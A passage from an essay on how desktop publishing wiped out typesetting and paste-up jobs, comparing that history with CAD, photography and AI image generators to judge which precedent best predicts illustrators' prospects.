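Desktop publishing is closer to illustration than CAD is, and it destroyed jobs faster. Before the mid-1980s, a magazine page passed through several trades. A designer sketched the layout, a typesetter keyed in the text and printed it on photographic paper, and a paste-up artist cut out the printed text and stuck it on a board. If the editor deleted a sentence, the typesetter had to set the paragraph again and the paste-up artist had to glue in the new one.

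Apple's Macintosh came out in 1984, and laser printers and the layout program PageMaker followed in 1985. A designer could now type the text, choose the lettering and arrange the page on one screen, without sending anything out.

The United States had about 65,000 typesetters and compositors in 1988. Official forecasters expected about 70,000 in 2000, but there were only 26,000. The forecast for typesetters who ran machines was the least accurate of the 338 that the government checked. The number of drafters fell 7% between 1988 and 2000. WhatTheyThink now describes typesetting services as "virtually gone". Paste-up artists are harder to count because many worked in studios and newspapers under other job titles, but their tasks disappeared just as completely.

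A strong union couldn't prevent typesetters from losing their work. Neuschatz (2017), in *As the Ink Fades*, recalls that the International Typographical Union set high standards for most of the twentieth century but lost its power as the work moved from type shops to office desks. Typesetters had survived earlier mechanisation. Brown (2022), in *Out of Sorts*, describes typography changing from a hand craft in the 1880s to a fully mechanised trade and then a digital one. The Linotype, introduced in the 1880s, cast a whole line of type at once but still needed a trained operator, and union typesetters got that job. A century later, designers operated the Macintosh themselves, which left typesetters without a role.

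Some typesetters became desktop publishers, who lay out pages on a computer for a company. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists compositors, typographers and layout artists among other names for the job, and notes that small firms often want desktop publishers to write and edit too. That job didn't last either, and Singulariki, a website that repeats official figures, puts the number of desktop publishers at 5,000 in 2024.

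Graphic designers did much better. The number of artists and commercial artists in the United States, a category that included designers and illustrators, rose 47%, from 184,000 in 1984 to 272,000 in 1995, while the number of all jobs rose 22%. Designers had been through mechanisation before, since the profession has always depended on the printing press, as *American Graphic Design in the 1990s* (2019) points out. But the employment figures don't measure pay, and many of the new designers were also doing the typesetters' work.

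The new tools also changed what clients expected. CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* reports that clients used to see ideas as marker sketches, which were obviously unfinished. Once designers showed them neat printed layouts, clients began to quibble over letter spacing before anyone had settled the concept. Other designers won work because they could produce a convincing mock-up quickly.

### Four tools compared

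| | Photography | CAD | Desktop publishing | Image generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it replaced | Painted likenesses, then engraved copies | Redrawing, lettering, corrections, copying | Typesetting and paste-up | Making the finished picture |
| Who operated it | Photographers and printers | Drafters, later engineers and architects | Designers and office staff | Clients, artists and the public |
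| Skill still needed | Posing, lighting, retouching | Knowledge of building and engineering | Layout and choice of type | Choosing, directing and correcting |
| Speed of spread | About 20 years for portraits | About 20 years on desktop computers | 10 to 15 years | Months to a few years |
| Cost per picture | A portrait fell from 75 francs to under 2 | Fewer hours per drawing | Little beyond the designer's time | Often a few cents |
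| Total demand | Far more portraits and printed pictures | Probably more drawings | More designers' jobs | Far more pictures, unclear effect on paid ones |
| Could displaced workers move to it? | Some, as colourists or retouchers | Mostly, with retraining | Some, into a job that then shrank | Yes, but clients can use it too |

The entry on cost understates how much image generators differ from the other cases. Someone who made 200 pictures a month on NovelAI's $10 plan would pay 5 cents for each, while an illustrator might charge £500. CAD never cut the cost of a drawing by anything close to that ratio, because most of the cost was still an engineer's or drafter's time.

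### The case for treating generators as one more tool

All four tools made it cheaper to carry out an existing idea. In each case, customers had been paying for several things at once, and some of these survived. People at first thought customers were paying only for the trade's slowest and most visible skill, such as a miniaturist's brushwork or a drafter's lettering.

Illustration has the same mixture. Reading a manuscript and finding the right image for its cover resembles the drafter's knowledge of how a house fits together. An illustrator who generates a background and paints the figures herself is in the same position as a drafter in the 1980s, and may simply work faster. Her income then depends on how many more pictures clients want when each takes less time.

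Clients who send a generated picture with the brief may focus on small details too early, as clients did with the first computer layouts. Some may then need an illustrator to rescue the project.

The earlier tools took longer to do their full damage than people remember. The number of drafters held up through the 1980s and 1990s and then fell, so it would have been too early in 1995 to conclude that CAD was harmless.

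### What is new about image generators

Image generators were trained on artists' own pictures, whereas CAD didn't need drafters' old drawings to work. The nearest precedent may be type design, because American copyright law doesn't protect typeface designs and companies freely copied older ones for their new machines. But desktop computers then couldn't produce a new picture in a living illustrator's style on request.

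Whether payment for training matters to artists' incomes, as well as to fairness, depends on the amount. Suppose a company has a million subscribers paying $10 a month, or $120 million a year, and pays 10% of that to the artists whose work trained its program. If 500,000 artists share the $12 million equally, each gets $24 a year, which wouldn't replace one lost commission. The right to refuse training could be worth more, at least to an artist whose style clients would pay to license if the program couldn't imitate it.

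Clients can also do without an artist altogether, much as office staff began to lay out their own newsletters in the 1980s and engineers now make their own drawings. Image generators, however, supply more of the skill than those earlier programs did. PageMaker set the type neatly, but an office manager with no eye for design still produced an ugly newsletter. Engineers could take over drafting because they already understood the machines they were drawing. A client who can't draw can get a polished picture from a generator, and needs only enough judgement to tell whether it suits the job.

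The most serious difference may be that one image generator can produce so many styles. When cameras took over realistic portraits and later magazine pages, painters and illustrators could turn to styles that cameras couldn't capture. An illustrator who gives up watercolour for manga or cartoons today still competes with the same generator. She can move to animation, long comics, originals on paper or work for clients who want her in particular. But those markets are smaller than the range of styles that cameras left to artists, and generators are improving at some of this work.

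### Which case fits best

CAD is a good guide to digital drawing, where artists use the tool themselves and clients still need them. It also fits a games studio whose concept artists use an image generator. It is a poor guide to small commissions for logos, portraits and blog pictures, because clients could do without an artist as soon as image generators arrived, whereas engineers took decades to do without drafters.

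For those commissions, desktop publishing fits better. Optimists like this precedent because the number of designers grew so quickly, but they assume that illustrators are in the designer's position. Designers kept their jobs because they decided what the page should look like, while typesetters, who carried out those decisions, lost theirs. Illustrators do both. When a client mainly wants someone to carry out a decision already made, the illustrator is in the typesetter's position, and a graphic designer with an image generator can do the work instead. On Upwork, illustration's share of job posts shrank much faster than graphic design's in the year to 2026. One year on one website is weak evidence, but the decline is closer to what happened to typesetters than to what happened to drafters in their first twenty years with CAD.
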